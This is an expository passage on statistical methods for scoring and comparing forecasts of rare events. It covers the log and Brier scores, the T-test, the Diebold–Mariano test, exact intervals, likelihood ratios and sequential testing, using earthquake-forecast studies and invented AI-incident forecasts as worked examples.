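The log score also simplifies comparisons across categories because it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it is essentially the only proper score with this property. The Brier score also depends on the other probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to misuse, 30% to malfunction and 10% to unsanctioned action, and another gives 45%, 45% and 10%. If the incident is an unsanctioned action, both get the same log score because both gave it 10%, but the second gets a better Brier score (a penalty of 1.215 against 1.26).

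The best argument for the Brier score is that no forecast on a yes/no question can lose more than one point. Under the log score, a forecaster who said 1 in 10,000 loses 13.3 bits if the event occurs, or if somebody wrongly records that it did, so one disputed incident could outweigh years of good forecasts. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score where overconfidence could kill people, as in an alarm system, and the Brier score where it is less dangerous. Their advice favours the log score for severe AI incidents. Graders could also report the Brier score to show whether the ranking depends on a few very improbable events.

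### Forecasts of zero

A forecaster who gives a cell a rate of zero loses nothing if the cell stays empty and an infinite amount if an event occurs there. No later success can make up for an infinite loss, and a grader can't rank two forecasters who have both had one. Even if that loss is fair to a forecaster who considers the event impossible, many zeros don't express that certainty. The forecaster may have rounded down a small number, or built the forecast from past incidents that happened to include none of that kind.

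Some graders set a floor, raising any probability below it to a minimum value. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that the log score with a floor is no longer strictly proper. Its main experiments on training an AI model to forecast events used the Brier score, which needs no floor. Suppose a grader raises every probability below 1% to 1% but leaves the probability of the opposite answer unchanged. A forecaster who says "never" then gets credit for 1% if the event occurs and 100% if it doesn't, which adds up to 101%. Anyone who believes the true probability is below about 2.7% can expect a better score by saying "never" than by reporting that belief.

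Kagan avoids this by changing the forecast rather than the score. He and Jackson spread 1% of the total rate evenly over each region as part of their published forecast, so its probabilities still sum to one. The even spread matters because a short catalogue shows earthquakes in only a few tight clusters, although over decades they occur along whole fault systems. A short record of AI incidents probably also leaves out many kinds of harm. Reducing the rest of the forecast by 1% lowers the score by at most 0.0145 bits per event, which is small given that the even spread limits the loss on any one event to 6.6 bits. Kagan admits that the 1% figure is ad hoc.

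The remedy needs one change for AI incidents. Kagan and Jackson spread 1% of their own forecast's total, which doesn't help a forecaster who expects no incidents, because 1% of zero is still zero. Such a forecaster could instead add 99% of their own rates to 1% of the reference forecast's rates. With B's forecast of two incidents a year as the reference, this raises the forecast from zero to 0.02 incidents a year. In a year without incidents, the forecaster then scores 2.86 bits above the reference, compared with 2.89 for a forecast of exactly zero. In a year with five incidents, the forecaster scores 30.4 bits below the reference, and would need eleven years without incidents to recover.

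## Where the standard error comes from

A different set of five incidents would have given the same forecaster a different score. In the category example, the gain over equal shares was 0.13 bits per event, but it would have been 0.45 if the unsanctioned action had been a malfunction. Seismologists calculate the standard error of a score in two ways, which can give very different results when there are few events. Kagan calculates it from the forecast before any events occur, while CSEP's T-test estimates it from the events that occurred.

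### The spread a forecast implies

Suppose the forecast gives category k a share p_k and the reference gives it q_k. Each incident in that category then adds log₂(p_k/q_k) bits to the gain. If the forecast is right, an incident falls into category k with probability p_k, so the expected gain from one incident and its variance are

$$I=\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{q_k},\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_k p_k\left(\log_2\frac{p_k}{q_k}-I\right)^2$$

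For n independent incidents, the standard error of the gain per event is σ/√n. The table gives this error for the category forecast, whose expected gain is 0.29 bits.

| Category | Forecast share | Bits per incident | Distance from 0.29 | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Malfunction | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| Unsanctioned action | 0.1 | −1.74 | −2.03 | 0.41 |

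The variance is 0.66, so the standard error is 0.81 bits for one incident and 0.81/√5, or 0.36 bits, for the average of five. The observed gain of 0.13 is less than half a standard error below 0.29, so the five incidents give no reason to doubt the forecast.

Kagan applied the same formulas to his northwest Pacific forecast, with map cells in place of categories, and got a standard deviation of 2.21 bits for a single earthquake. For the 108 earthquakes in his test, the standard error is about 0.21 bits, which is small compared with the expected gain of 2.36 bits. With five earthquakes it would have been 0.99 bits, and a 95% interval would have run from about 0.4 to 4.3 bits, or a probability gain of 1.3 to 20.

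That interval assumes that the average score follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The central limit theorem guarantees this for large numbers of independent events, but not for small ones. Kagan checks the shape with two coefficients, both of which are zero for a Gaussian. If μ_k is the expected k-th power of the distance from the mean, they are

$$\text{skewness}=\frac{\mu_3}{\mu_2^{3/2}},\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac{\mu_4}{\mu_2^{2}}-3$$

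Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is, and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. They were −0.66 and 0.37 for one northwest Pacific earthquake, and −0.02 and −0.04 for the full set of 108. The distribution for the full set is therefore close enough to a Gaussian for most purposes.

The category forecast is more lopsided, because one rare category carries a large loss. Its skewness is −1.42 for one incident and shrinks with the square root of the number of incidents, so it is still −0.63 for five and takes about 200 incidents to reach −0.1. The Gaussian interval for five incidents, 0.29 plus or minus 0.71, extends up to 1.00 bits per event. No incident can add more than 0.85 bits, so the part of the interval above 0.85 is impossible.

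Kagan's standard error can be calculated even for a single event, because it needs only the two forecasts. However, it assumes that the forecast is right. Kagan notes that a forecaster could have the same expected gain of 2.36 bits with a forecast that spreads all the earthquakes evenly over 19% of the region. Every earthquake inside that area would have the same ratio, so the standard error would be zero, but a single earthquake outside it would give the forecaster an infinite loss.

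A grader can equally well assume that the reference is right and each category has a one-third chance. The forecaster should then expect to lose 0.35 bits per event, with a standard error of 0.48 for five incidents. The observed gain of 0.13 bits is one standard error above that, so the record is also compatible with random guessing.

The same calculation works for any pair of forecasts, but using it to choose between them can lead to contradictions. Molchan (2011), in *On the Testing of Seismicity Models*, constructed a case with 300 earthquakes and two forecasts that differ in only two cells. Forecast A gives one of these cells 1.9% of the earthquakes and the other 0.1%, and forecast B does the reverse. If the two cells turn out to have equal numbers of earthquakes, A and B tie. But if A were right, its expected lead would be 0.077 bits per event, with a standard error of 0.034. A tie is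 more than two standard errors below that, so a grader who starts by assuming A has to reject A and, by symmetry, one who starts by assuming B has to reject B. According to Molchan, the CSEP researchers had encountered this kind of mutual rejection with their likelihood-ratio test.

### The spread among the events that occurred

Rhoades, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient testing of earthquake forecasting models*, proposed the T-test as a more direct comparison. It adapts Student's paired t-test, which statisticians use to check whether two sets of matched measurements differ on average, and doesn't require the grader to assume that either forecast is right. For each event, let xᵢ be the base-2 logarithm of A's rate divided by B's rate in the cell where the event occurred, and let x̄ be the average of these. The gain per event and the test statistic are

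$$\bar g=\bar x-\frac{1.443\,(\Lambda_A-\Lambda_B)}{n},\qquad t=\frac{\bar g}{s/\sqrt n},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The standard error is s/√n. To get a 95% interval, the grader multiplies it by a number from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in s. This multiplier is close to 2 for large samples but 2.78 for five events.

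In the category example, the forecast and the reference expect the same total, so the gain per event is x̄. The five values are 0.85 three times, −0.15 and −1.74, which gives a standard error of 0.51 bits. The interval is therefore 0.13 plus or minus 1.4, or from −1.27 to 1.53. It covers almost all possible results and extends well beyond the best one.

Other sets of five incidents would have changed the T-test's standard error a great deal, while Kagan's would have stayed at 0.36.

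| Misuse | Malfunction | Unsanctioned action | Gain (bits per event) | Standard error from the forecast | Standard error from the events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0 |

Unsanctioned actions account for nearly two-thirds of the variance that the forecast implies. But even if the forecast is right, 59% of five-incident samples will contain none. In those samples, the T-test's standard error is at most 0.25 and the forecaster's gain is largest. A grader using the T-test is therefore most likely to be overconfident about a forecaster when no unsanctioned action has yet exposed the forecaster's weakness.

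This happened to the TripleS model in the northwest Pacific. In 2009, it led the DBM model by 0.67 bits per event, and Eberhard and colleagues calculated an interval of plus or minus 0.25 from 32 earthquakes. The following year, an earthquake occurred in a cell where TripleS had forecast a rate of 10⁻¹⁰. DBM then led by 0.29 bits per event, with an interval of plus or minus 1.5. That one earthquake, out of 36, had made the interval six times as wide, a risk that the 2009 interval did not reflect.

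Rhoades and colleagues call the T-test approximate because it assumes that the gains from individual events follow a Gaussian distribution, or that there are enough events for their average to do so. Taroni, Zechar and Marzocchi (2014), in *Assessing annual global M6+ seismicity forecasts*, tested whether the gains were Gaussian for three models over four years, each with 91 to 108 earthquakes. The gains failed the test in every comparison. With about a hundred earthquakes, the researchers could have relied on the central limit theorem, but they were cautious and didn't use the T-test.

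They used two tests that depend less on the size of each gain. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, or W-test, ranks the gains by size and assumes only that they are distributed symmetrically around their median. The Sign-test just counts how many events favoured each model. Both tests concern the median, so they can favour a model that the log score ranks far behind. In 2009, the Sign-test favoured TripleS over DBM, although TripleS trailed by roughly 900 bits in total. TripleS had the higher rate for most of the earthquakes but had given a rate of zero to some of the cells where one occurred. (The researchers replaced the zeros with 10⁻³⁰⁰ so that they could calculate a score.)

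The median gain seems the wrong quantity to test for severe AI incidents, because it can favor a forecaster who is slightly better on most incidents but rules out the worst one.

All these tests also require prospective forecasts. Researchers combined HKJ, a California earthquake model, with other models and fitted the combinations to the earthquakes of 2006–2010. Five of the combinations were significantly better than HKJ on those same earthquakes, even after a penalty for the fitted parameters. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022) found that none was significantly better on the 40 earthquakes of the next ten years (*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*). They attribute the change to unstable fits, and a standard error for fixed forecasts doesn't account for that instability.

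### When every event has the same ratio

The T-test fails for the two forecasters who expected six and two incidents. Every incident adds the same 1.58 bits to A's lead, so the five values of xᵢ are identical and the estimated standard error is zero. A's gain of 0.43 bits per event then appears infinitely significant.

Subtracting the penalty for predicted events doesn't reduce the standard error. Seismologists divide this penalty equally among the events that occurred, as in *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential* (2019). Subtracting the same amount from every event's score leaves the differences between events unchanged.

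A's lead depends entirely on how many incidents occur. If the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of five, its standard deviation is √5, or 2.24. At 1.58 bits per incident, A's total gain has a standard error of 3.5 bits. The actual gain was 2.15 bits, so it could easily be due to chance.

If incidents are independent, the variance of the total gain is approximately Σxᵢ². The T-test instead uses the squared distances from the average, which leaves out n x̄². In the category example, x̄ is only 0.13, so the T-test omits just 0.09 out of 5.2, which hardly matters. For the forecasts of six and two incidents, it omits the whole variance. The T-test may therefore be tolerable for comparing how two forecasters divide the same total among categories, but not for comparing how many incidents they expect.

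If the true average is 3.64 incidents a year, the two forecasts have the same expected score and are equally good. A grader using the T-test would still find a decisive winner in every year with at least two incidents. Rhoades and colleagues expected the test to become more dependable as earthquakes accumulate, but here it never does, because the estimated standard error would still be zero after a century with 500 incidents.

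### Four hundred comparisons of equal forecasts

These two forecasters are an extreme case, but the T-test also fails on realistic earthquake forecasts. Brehmer and colleagues constructed pairs of forecasts that they knew to be equally good by mixing two of the Italian models, FCM (also written FMC) and LG. Each day, a random draw decided which mixture got FCM's forecast and which got LG's, so neither mixture can have an advantage over many draws.

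In 400 repetitions of this comparison, a sound test at the 10% level should find a significant difference in about 40. The T-test found a significant difference in 186 of them, or 46.5%.

The models issued a new seven-day forecast every day, so each earthquake counted seven times, which could have been part of the problem. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only the Monday forecasts, which don't overlap. The difference was then significant by the T-test in 212 of the 400 comparisons, or 53%.

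Brehmer and colleagues give two main reasons why the T-test's standard error is too small. The test calculates its variance only from the logarithms of the rates in cells where earthquakes occurred, but the gain also depends on the expected totals, which come from every cell, including the empty ones. The test also ignores dependence between places and between periods, as when one earthquake sets off others nearby. The researchers say they know of no setting in which the T-test gives correct results for equally good forecasts.

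Brehmer and colleagues recommend keeping the information gain but replacing the test with one that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. On the 400 pairs of equal forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano test gave significant results about as often as it should. It also detected a real difference, favouring the better LM model every time the researchers compared it with the mixtures.

Replacing the test changes the conclusions about the Italian models. In the table, a statistic above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

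| Comparison | Gain (bits per earthquake) | T-test statistic | T-test statistic, Mondays only | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM over LG | 1.33 | 24.0 | 8.5 | 2.45 |
| LM over FCM | 0.36 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 1.56 |
| Newer weighted average over LM | 0.08 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 1.17 |

All three differences are significant under the T-test, but only the largest is significant under the Diebold–Mariano test. LM's lead over FCM, which looked overwhelming, has a Diebold–Mariano p-value of 0.06.

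CSEP researchers seem to have accepted some of this criticism. Warner Marzocchi, one of Brehmer's co-authors, helped build LM and also worked on the 2014 study that avoided the T-test. But the *Evaluations Definition* guide for floatCSEP, software for running forecast experiments, still lists the paired T-test as a standard evaluation.

### Scoring every period

The Diebold–Mariano test starts from a score difference for every period, whether or not anything happened in it. Let d_t be A's log score minus B's in period t, added up over all cells, and let d̄ be the average over T periods. The test statistic is

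$$z=\sqrt{T}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\gamma_l$$

Here γ̂₀ is the variance of the score differences, and γ̂_l is the covariance between differences l periods apart. If the forecasts are equally good and the series is long enough, z follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of one.

The covariances allow for dependence between nearby periods. The grader chooses L so that differences more than L periods apart are uncorrelated. For the Italian forecasts, Brehmer and colleagues set L to 6, because seven-day forecasts issued up to six days apart overlap. If AI forecasters issued a four-week forecast every week, L would have to be at least 3, and larger if incidents cluster. The test also works with other proper scores, such as the Brier score on yes/no questions.

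Suppose the grader divides the year into days for the forecasts of six and two, and the five incidents fall on different days. A gains 1.57 bits on each of those five days and loses 0.016 bits on each of the other 360. Including the quiet days adds the variation that the T-test missed, and the standard error of the total is 3.5 bits, the same as under the Poisson distribution. The statistic is 0.61, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.27. If the two forecasts were equally good, the Poisson probability of five or more incidents would be 0.30, so the test is close to correct here.

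However, it needs a long series. Brehmer and colleagues say that values of T in the low thousands typically suffice, and they had 5,514 forecast days. Collecting 2,000 forecasts takes about five and a half years if they are daily, 38 years if weekly and 500 years if quarterly. A grader of AI incidents who wants a series that long within a few years therefore has to score daily.

Daily scoring makes the series longer without adding evidence. If neither forecaster changes their forecast during the year, the total gain depends only on the number of incidents, however finely the grader divides the year. With an average of five incidents, the total gain has a skewness of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Reducing that to 0.1 takes an average of about a hundred incidents. The Italian record covered 5,514 days and included 262 different earthquakes. At five incidents a year, an AI record would include about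 75 incidents after the same fifteen years.

In quieter years, the test can mislead as badly as the T-test. If no incidents occur, A scores 0.016 bits less than B every day, so the estimated variance is zero and B's lead appears infinitely significant. With one incident, B leads by 4.19 bits and the test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.004. But if the two forecasts were equally good, one year in eight would have one incident or none.

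## What a handful of events can settle

The T-test and the Diebold–Mariano test both estimate chance variation from the record itself, and a year with five incidents, or none, provides too little data for that. But a forecast gives a probability to every possible record, and when the counts are small, a grader can add up these probabilities directly, without a bell curve or an estimated standard error.

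### Exact intervals

Five incidents occurred in the invented year, so the exact 95% interval for the true mean is 1.62 to 11.67 incidents a year. With a mean below 1.62, the probability of five or more incidents would be less than 2.5%, and with a mean above 11.67, so would the probability of five or fewer. The interval contains both forecaster A's forecast of six and forecaster B's forecast of two.

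| Events that occurred | Lowest mean in the interval | Highest mean in the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 11.67 |
| 10 | 4.80 | 18.39 |
| 20 | 12.22 | 30.89 |
| 100 | 81.36 | 121.63 |

With five events, the highest mean is about seven times the lowest. It takes 100 events to reduce that ratio to 1.5.

A's gain over B depends only on the number of incidents, so an interval for the mean gives an interval for the information gain. If the true mean is μ, A's expected gain is 1.585μ − 5.77 bits a year, so the interval for the gain runs from −3.2 to 12.7 bits. Since it includes zero, the grader can't prefer either forecaster. A would need at least nine incidents in the year for the whole interval to lie above zero. A single year could never put the whole interval below zero, in B's favor, because even a year without incidents is compatible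 with means up to 3.69, and the two forecasts are equally good at a mean of 3.64.

For yes/no questions, Serafini and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which applies the same reasoning to the binomial distribution. If x of N questions resolve yes, the limits for the true probability are

$$p_L=B\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,x,\,N-x+1\right),\qquad p_U=B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,x+1,\,N-x\right)$$

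where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval and B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability. When x is zero, the lower limit is zero. If the five incidents fall in five different months, the interval for the monthly probability runs from 15.2% to 72.3%. B's forecast of 15.4% is just inside it. A's expected gain over twelve such questions is then somewhere between −2.4 and 10.2 bits.

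### Testing one forecast at a time

A grader can also check whether the record is too improbable under a single forecast. CSEP's N-test does this for the total count, rejecting a forecast when either tail has a probability below 0.025. Five or more incidents have a probability of 0.053 under B's forecast of two, and five or fewer have a probability of 0.45 under A's forecast of six, so both forecasts pass. With a sixth incident, the test would have rejected B, because six or more have a probability of 0.017 under its forecast. The test rejects A if there are fewer than two incidents or more than eleven, so both forecasts pass at any count from two to five.

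*There are natural scores* (Greenland, 2021) suggests converting such probabilities into bits of surprise by taking −log₂. Five incidents give 1.2 bits of surprise under A and 4.2 bits under B, which is slightly more than the surprise of getting four heads in a row with a fair coin.

The original test of rates could wrongly reject very low forecasts, a flaw that Zechar, Gerstenberger and Rhoades (2010) describe in *Likelihood-based Tests for Evaluating Space-Rate-Magnitude Earthquake Forecasts*. The test calculated the forecast's probability of the observed count or fewer, and rejected the forecast if this was close to either zero or one. A forecast of 0.0015 events gives a probability of 0.9985 to no events, so the test would have rejected it when no events occurred, as it had predicted. Testing the two tails separately avoids this problem, which would otherwise affect almost every forecast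 of a severe AI incident.

They also found that a forecast can pass a test of the whole record while getting the locations wrong, and they recommend testing the number, locations and magnitudes separately. An incident forecaster could likewise pass a test of the total but fail a test of the categories.

When a forecast has thousands of cells, no short formula gives the probability of a record as unlikely as the real one, so CSEP uses simulation. For their test in the western Pacific, Eberhard and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial earthquake catalogues from each forecast and calculated the likelihood of each catalogue. They rejected a forecast if fewer than 5% of its catalogues had a lower likelihood than the actual one.

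For small counts, Rhoades and colleagues replaced the simulation with an exact calculation. The forecast determines the possible scores for a single event and their probabilities. Combining that distribution with itself (a convolution) gives the distribution for two events, and repeating the step extends it to any number of events.

Under the forecast of 60% misuse, 30% malfunction and 10% unsanctioned action, the five actual incidents (three, one and one, respectively) have a total log score of −7.27 bits. The probabilities of all sets of five that score this low or lower add up to 0.37 (the bell curve gives 0.33), so the record is quite ordinary for this forecast. Rejecting the forecast at the 5% level would take something like three unsanctioned actions, or two of them and at least two malfunctions. Two unsanctioned actions and three cases of misuse would not be enough.

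Tests like these often fail to expose a poor forecast. Bray and Schoenberg (2013), in *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting*, warn that the standard numerical tests have this weakness, known as low power, and may mislead anyone who uses them to compare models. CSEP's R-test, which was meant for comparisons, calculates the ratio of two forecasts' likelihoods and checks whether that ratio is unusual in catalogues simulated from one of them. A poor result counts only against the forecast used in the simulation and doesn't show that the other one is better. Eberhard and colleagues left the test out because its results can be misread this way.

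Suppose B's rival had forecast 20 incidents instead of six, and six occurred. The N-test rejects B even though six incidents are 66 times as probable under B's forecast of two as under the rival's forecast of 20.

### Likelihood ratios as evidence

A grader can compare two forecasts using the likelihood ratio itself, which was 4.45 to 1 in favor of A in the invented year. The ratio needs no correction for a small sample, but the grader still has to decide how strong that evidence is.

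A grader can use the likelihood ratio of 4.45 as a Bayes factor and multiply the prior odds by it. If A and B seemed equally likely to be right, the odds become 4.45 to 1 in favor of A, which is a probability of 82%. If the prior odds were ten to one against A, the probability becomes 31%. Both figures assume that one of the two forecasts is right.

The ratio can also be treated as the result of a bet, which requires no prior odds. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposes this as a replacement for the p-value. Suppose A stakes one unit of play money against B, at odds that are fair if B is right. A chooses how much to receive for each possible count, provided that the payoffs are never negative and average one unit under B's probabilities. If A believes in a forecast of six, the best choice in the long run is to make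 each payoff equal to the likelihood ratio. This satisfies the condition, because

$$\sum_n \frac{P_A(n)}{P_B(n)}\,P_B(n)=\sum_n P_A(n)=1$$

If B's forecast is true, the ratio of A's likelihood to B's is never negative and averages one. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, since otherwise its average would exceed one. The same is true with A and B exchanged. This bound holds for any number of events, including one.

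For n incidents in a year, the ratio in A's favour is 3ⁿ × e⁻⁴. It first exceeds 20 at seven incidents, where it is 40. If A is right, seven or more incidents occur in 39% of years. A 20-to-1 verdict for B requires a year without incidents, which happens 14% of the time if B is right. With one incident, the ratio favours B by only 18 to 1. Wrong verdicts occur in 0.5% of years if B is right and 0.2% if A is right, far less often than the guarantee allows.

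So a year of incidents usually doesn't produce a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, even between two forecasts that differ by a factor of three. Shafer suggests that a ratio of 5, slightly more than the 4.45 here, might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

Greenland objects that a researcher using betting scores can choose among infinitely many bets and needs a reason, connected to the purpose of the study, for choosing one. This is a fair objection to tests with only one hypothesis, but it has less force here because both forecasters fixed the bet in advance by publishing their probabilities. Greenland also wants examples where the assumptions behind the probabilities are uncertain. This concern fully applies to AI incidents, because all the figures above assume Poisson counts.

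### Checking the record before the year ends

People who grade forecasts of rare incidents will be tempted to check the record early, perhaps after a bad month, but ordinary significance tests aren't valid if graders can stop whenever the results look significant. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated this kind of stopping and found that common tests with a nominal error rate of 5% gave false positives up to 15% of the time.

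The likelihood ratio remains valid evidence if the grader stops early or continues past the planned end, for any reason. According to Ville's inequality, if B's forecast is true, the probability that the likelihood ratio favoring A over B ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the grader keeps watching. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) builds a theory of testing on this property.

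In the example, A's stake triples at every incident and shrinks by about 1.1% every day, so three incidents within the first 27 days are enough to reach 20. If A is right, a grader who checks daily and stops at 20 will do so within the year about 51% of the time, compared with 39% for one who waits until December. If B is right, daily checking raises the rate of false verdicts from 0.5% to about 1.8%, still well below 5%. Three incidents in a month could have a common cause, and the guarantee applies only if B's forecast allows for that.

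This flexibility makes the test less powerful. An exact test of B's forecast at the 5% level, carried out once at the end of the year, needs only six incidents to reject it, and if A is right, at least that many occur in 55% of years. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge the same loss of power, although in their case study of rain forecasts the sequential and classical tests led to the same conclusions. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) applies the method to a single forecaster by testing whether outcomes occur as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. AI incidents may be months apart, so being able to continue a test seems worth some loss of power.

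### How many events a verdict takes

A grader can estimate the number of events needed before the forecast period starts. Suppose one forecaster has the right mean, μ, and a rival's forecast is too low by a factor of r. The accurate forecaster gains log₂ r bits on every event and loses 1.443 bits for each event expected beyond the rival's total. If the rival is too high by the same factor, both signs change. The accurate forecaster's expected gains in the two cases are

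$$G_{\text{low}}=\mu\left[\log_2 r-1.443\left(1-\tfrac1r\right)\right],\qquad G_{\text{high}}=\mu\left[1.443\,(r-1)-\log_2 r\right]$$

A ratio of 20 is 4.32 bits. Setting each gain to 4.32 bits and solving for μ gives the expected number of events at which the ratio's geometric mean is 20. Shafer calls this mean the implied target of a bet and recommends that researchers publish it with every test.

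| Error in the rival's forecast | Expected events needed if the rival is too low | Expected events needed if the rival is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 42 | 32 |
| Factor of 2 | 16 | 10 |
| Factor of 3 | 7 | 3.3 |
| Factor of 10 | 2 | 0.45 |

At five incidents a year, it takes about three years to show that a forecast is too low if it predicts half the true rate, and about eight years if it predicts two-thirds of it. Smaller errors require too many events to detect in practice. A forecast 10% below the true mean would take around 560 events to expose, and the 17% excess in one of the California models would take about 230 earthquakes, even if earthquakes were independent.

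The two columns differ because the evidence against a rival whose forecast is too low comes from events that occur, while the evidence against one whose forecast is too high comes from predicted events that don't. Each event that occurs contributes only the logarithm of the error. Each predicted event that fails to occur lowers the high rival's score by 1.443 bits, and the number of these grows in proportion to the error. When the error is a factor of ten, the accurate forecaster gains 2.0 bits per expected event over the low rival and 9.7 bits over the high one.

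An alarmist is therefore easier to expose than a complacent forecaster, at least for a given true rate. If a kind of disaster happens once every ten years on average, someone who forecasts one a year will be about 20-to-1 behind after four and a half years, nearly always because nothing has happened. Someone who forecasts one a century takes about 21 years to fall as far behind.

When the same two forecasts are compared under different true rates, the case that needs fewer events can take longer. If B's forecast of two a year is right, A's forecast of six is three times too high, and the table gives 3.3 expected events, which take 20 months at two a year. If A's forecast is right, the table gives seven events, which take 14 months at six a year.

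The actual ratio can also fall well short of an average of 20. Against a rival who forecasts half the true rate, the accurate forecaster has only a 53% chance of reaching 20 with 16 expected events. Raising that chance to about 80% takes 30 expected events, so the numbers in the table are best treated as minimums.

### When neither forecast is right

In practice, both forecasters will be wrong to some extent. If the true mean is 3.64 incidents a year, A and B are equally good, but there is still about a 10% chance that a single year produces a 20-to-1 verdict for one of them. Over ten years the chance rises to about 60%, because the total gain tends to move further from zero as incidents accumulate. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only the case where the losing forecast is exactly right.

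The exact interval is safer here because it allows for every possible true rate. To calculate how often it leads to a decision, Serafini and colleagues imagined 10,000 cells and two forecasts for the probability that a cell contains at least one earthquake, 0.001 and a third of that. About ten cells should contain an earthquake under the higher forecast, and about 3.3 under the lower one. For each possible number of such cells, they computed the Clopper–Pearson interval for the expected score difference and expressed a preference only if it excluded zero. With the log score, they preferred the higher forecast if at least 12 cells contained an earthquake and the lower one if at most one cell did.

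The last column of the table adds the likelihood ratio for the same two forecasts.

| True forecast | Interval prefers the true forecast | Interval gives no preference | Likelihood ratio reaches 20 for the true forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (0.001) | 30% | 70% | 67% |
| Lower (a third of that) | 15% | 85% | 57% |

The interval almost never favored the wrong forecast, but it often favored neither, even with ten expected events and a threefold difference between the forecasts. The Brier score did slightly worse when the higher forecast was true, correctly favoring it in 21% of cases, because it requires 13 cells instead of 12 to favor that forecast.

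Which of the last two columns to use depends on whether the grader wants to know which forecast is true or which is more useful. The likelihood ratio compares the two forecasts assuming that one of them is true. The interval covers every rate at which one forecast would have the better expected score, including rates that neither forecaster proposed.

Henzi and Ziegel's sequential test addresses the harder question without assuming independence or a particular distribution. Its null hypothesis is that one forecast is at least as good as the other every time, given what was known when the forecasts were issued. The challenger bets against the break-even probability, at which both forecasts have the same expected score, instead of the rival's probability. With daily questions, A therefore bets against a rate of 3.64 incidents a year instead of two, and the five incidents multiply A's stake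 by about 1.15 instead of 4.45. If A is right, A's stake takes an average of 4.7 years and 28 incidents to reach 20. If B is right, B's stake takes an average of 6.8 years and about 14 incidents. Reaching 20 shows only that the winner was better at least some of the time.

In a separate simulation, Serafini and colleagues tested how accurate the intervals are when a grader uses the bell curve anyway. They treated a five-year forecast for Italy with 8,993 cells as the truth, generated 10,000 artificial records from it, and compared it with versions that multiplied every probability by the same factor. For the log score, the 95% intervals contained the true score difference between 88% and 96% of the time, usually less than 95%. The researchers considered the bell curve accurate enough for the log score but not for the Brier score. The simulation treated cells as independent, which real earthquakes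 are not, so the intervals would probably miss the true difference more often in practice.

### Too few events for the categories

Spreading a few events over many cells can make a test useless. In *Statistical power of spatial earthquake forecast tests*, Asim, Hainzl and colleagues (2023) applied CSEP's S-test to a deliberately uninformative forecast that spread earthquakes evenly over the Earth. The S-test scales a forecast to the observed number of earthquakes, then uses simulation to check their locations. Any useful test should reject the even forecast, since large earthquakes occur mainly in narrow belts. On the usual fine grid, however, the S-test needed more than 32,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or above to reject it reliably, which is about 300 years' worth worldwide.

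An even forecast gives every cell the same rate, so only the last term of its Poisson log score, −log₂ n_c! for a cell with n_c earthquakes, depends on where the earthquakes happen. If no cell has more than one earthquake, this term is zero everywhere, and the record has the highest likelihood possible for n earthquakes under that forecast. The S-test rejects a forecast only when the likelihood is unusually low, so the even forecast passes. Khawaja, Hainzl and colleagues (2022) note in *Effects of Spatial Grid Resolution on the Statistical Power of Testing* that global tests usually have a few hundred earthquakes and 6.48 million cells.

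The same thing can happen with incident categories. Suppose all five incidents in a year are misuse, and a forecaster had given misuse, malfunction and unsanctioned action equal shares. Under that forecast, the probability that all five fall into the same category is 1.2%, so the test rejects it. Now suppose somebody splits each category into a hundred subcategories, and the forecaster gives all 300 equal shares. If each case of misuse is equally likely to fall into any of the hundred misuse subcategories, all five will fall into different ones about nine times out of ten. The forecast then gets the best possible result, even though every incident was misuse.

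The test also has little power with three categories. With five incidents, it rejects equal shares only when all five fall into the same category. If the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, that happens in 8% of years.

Asim and colleagues solved the problem by changing the grid. They used a method called Quadtree, which divides the map into four tiles and keeps dividing tiles into four only where the data justify smaller ones, so regions with many earthquakes get smaller cells than quiet regions. On such grids, the S-test reached its maximum power with as few as eight earthquakes. The group's 2022 conference abstract gave a minimum of four, and the slides that Khawaja and colleagues presented gave 16, so the exact number seems to depend on the setup. All three are far below 32,000, but they are for rejecting a forecast that ignores everything known about where earthquakes happen, which is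 much easier than separating two competent forecasts.

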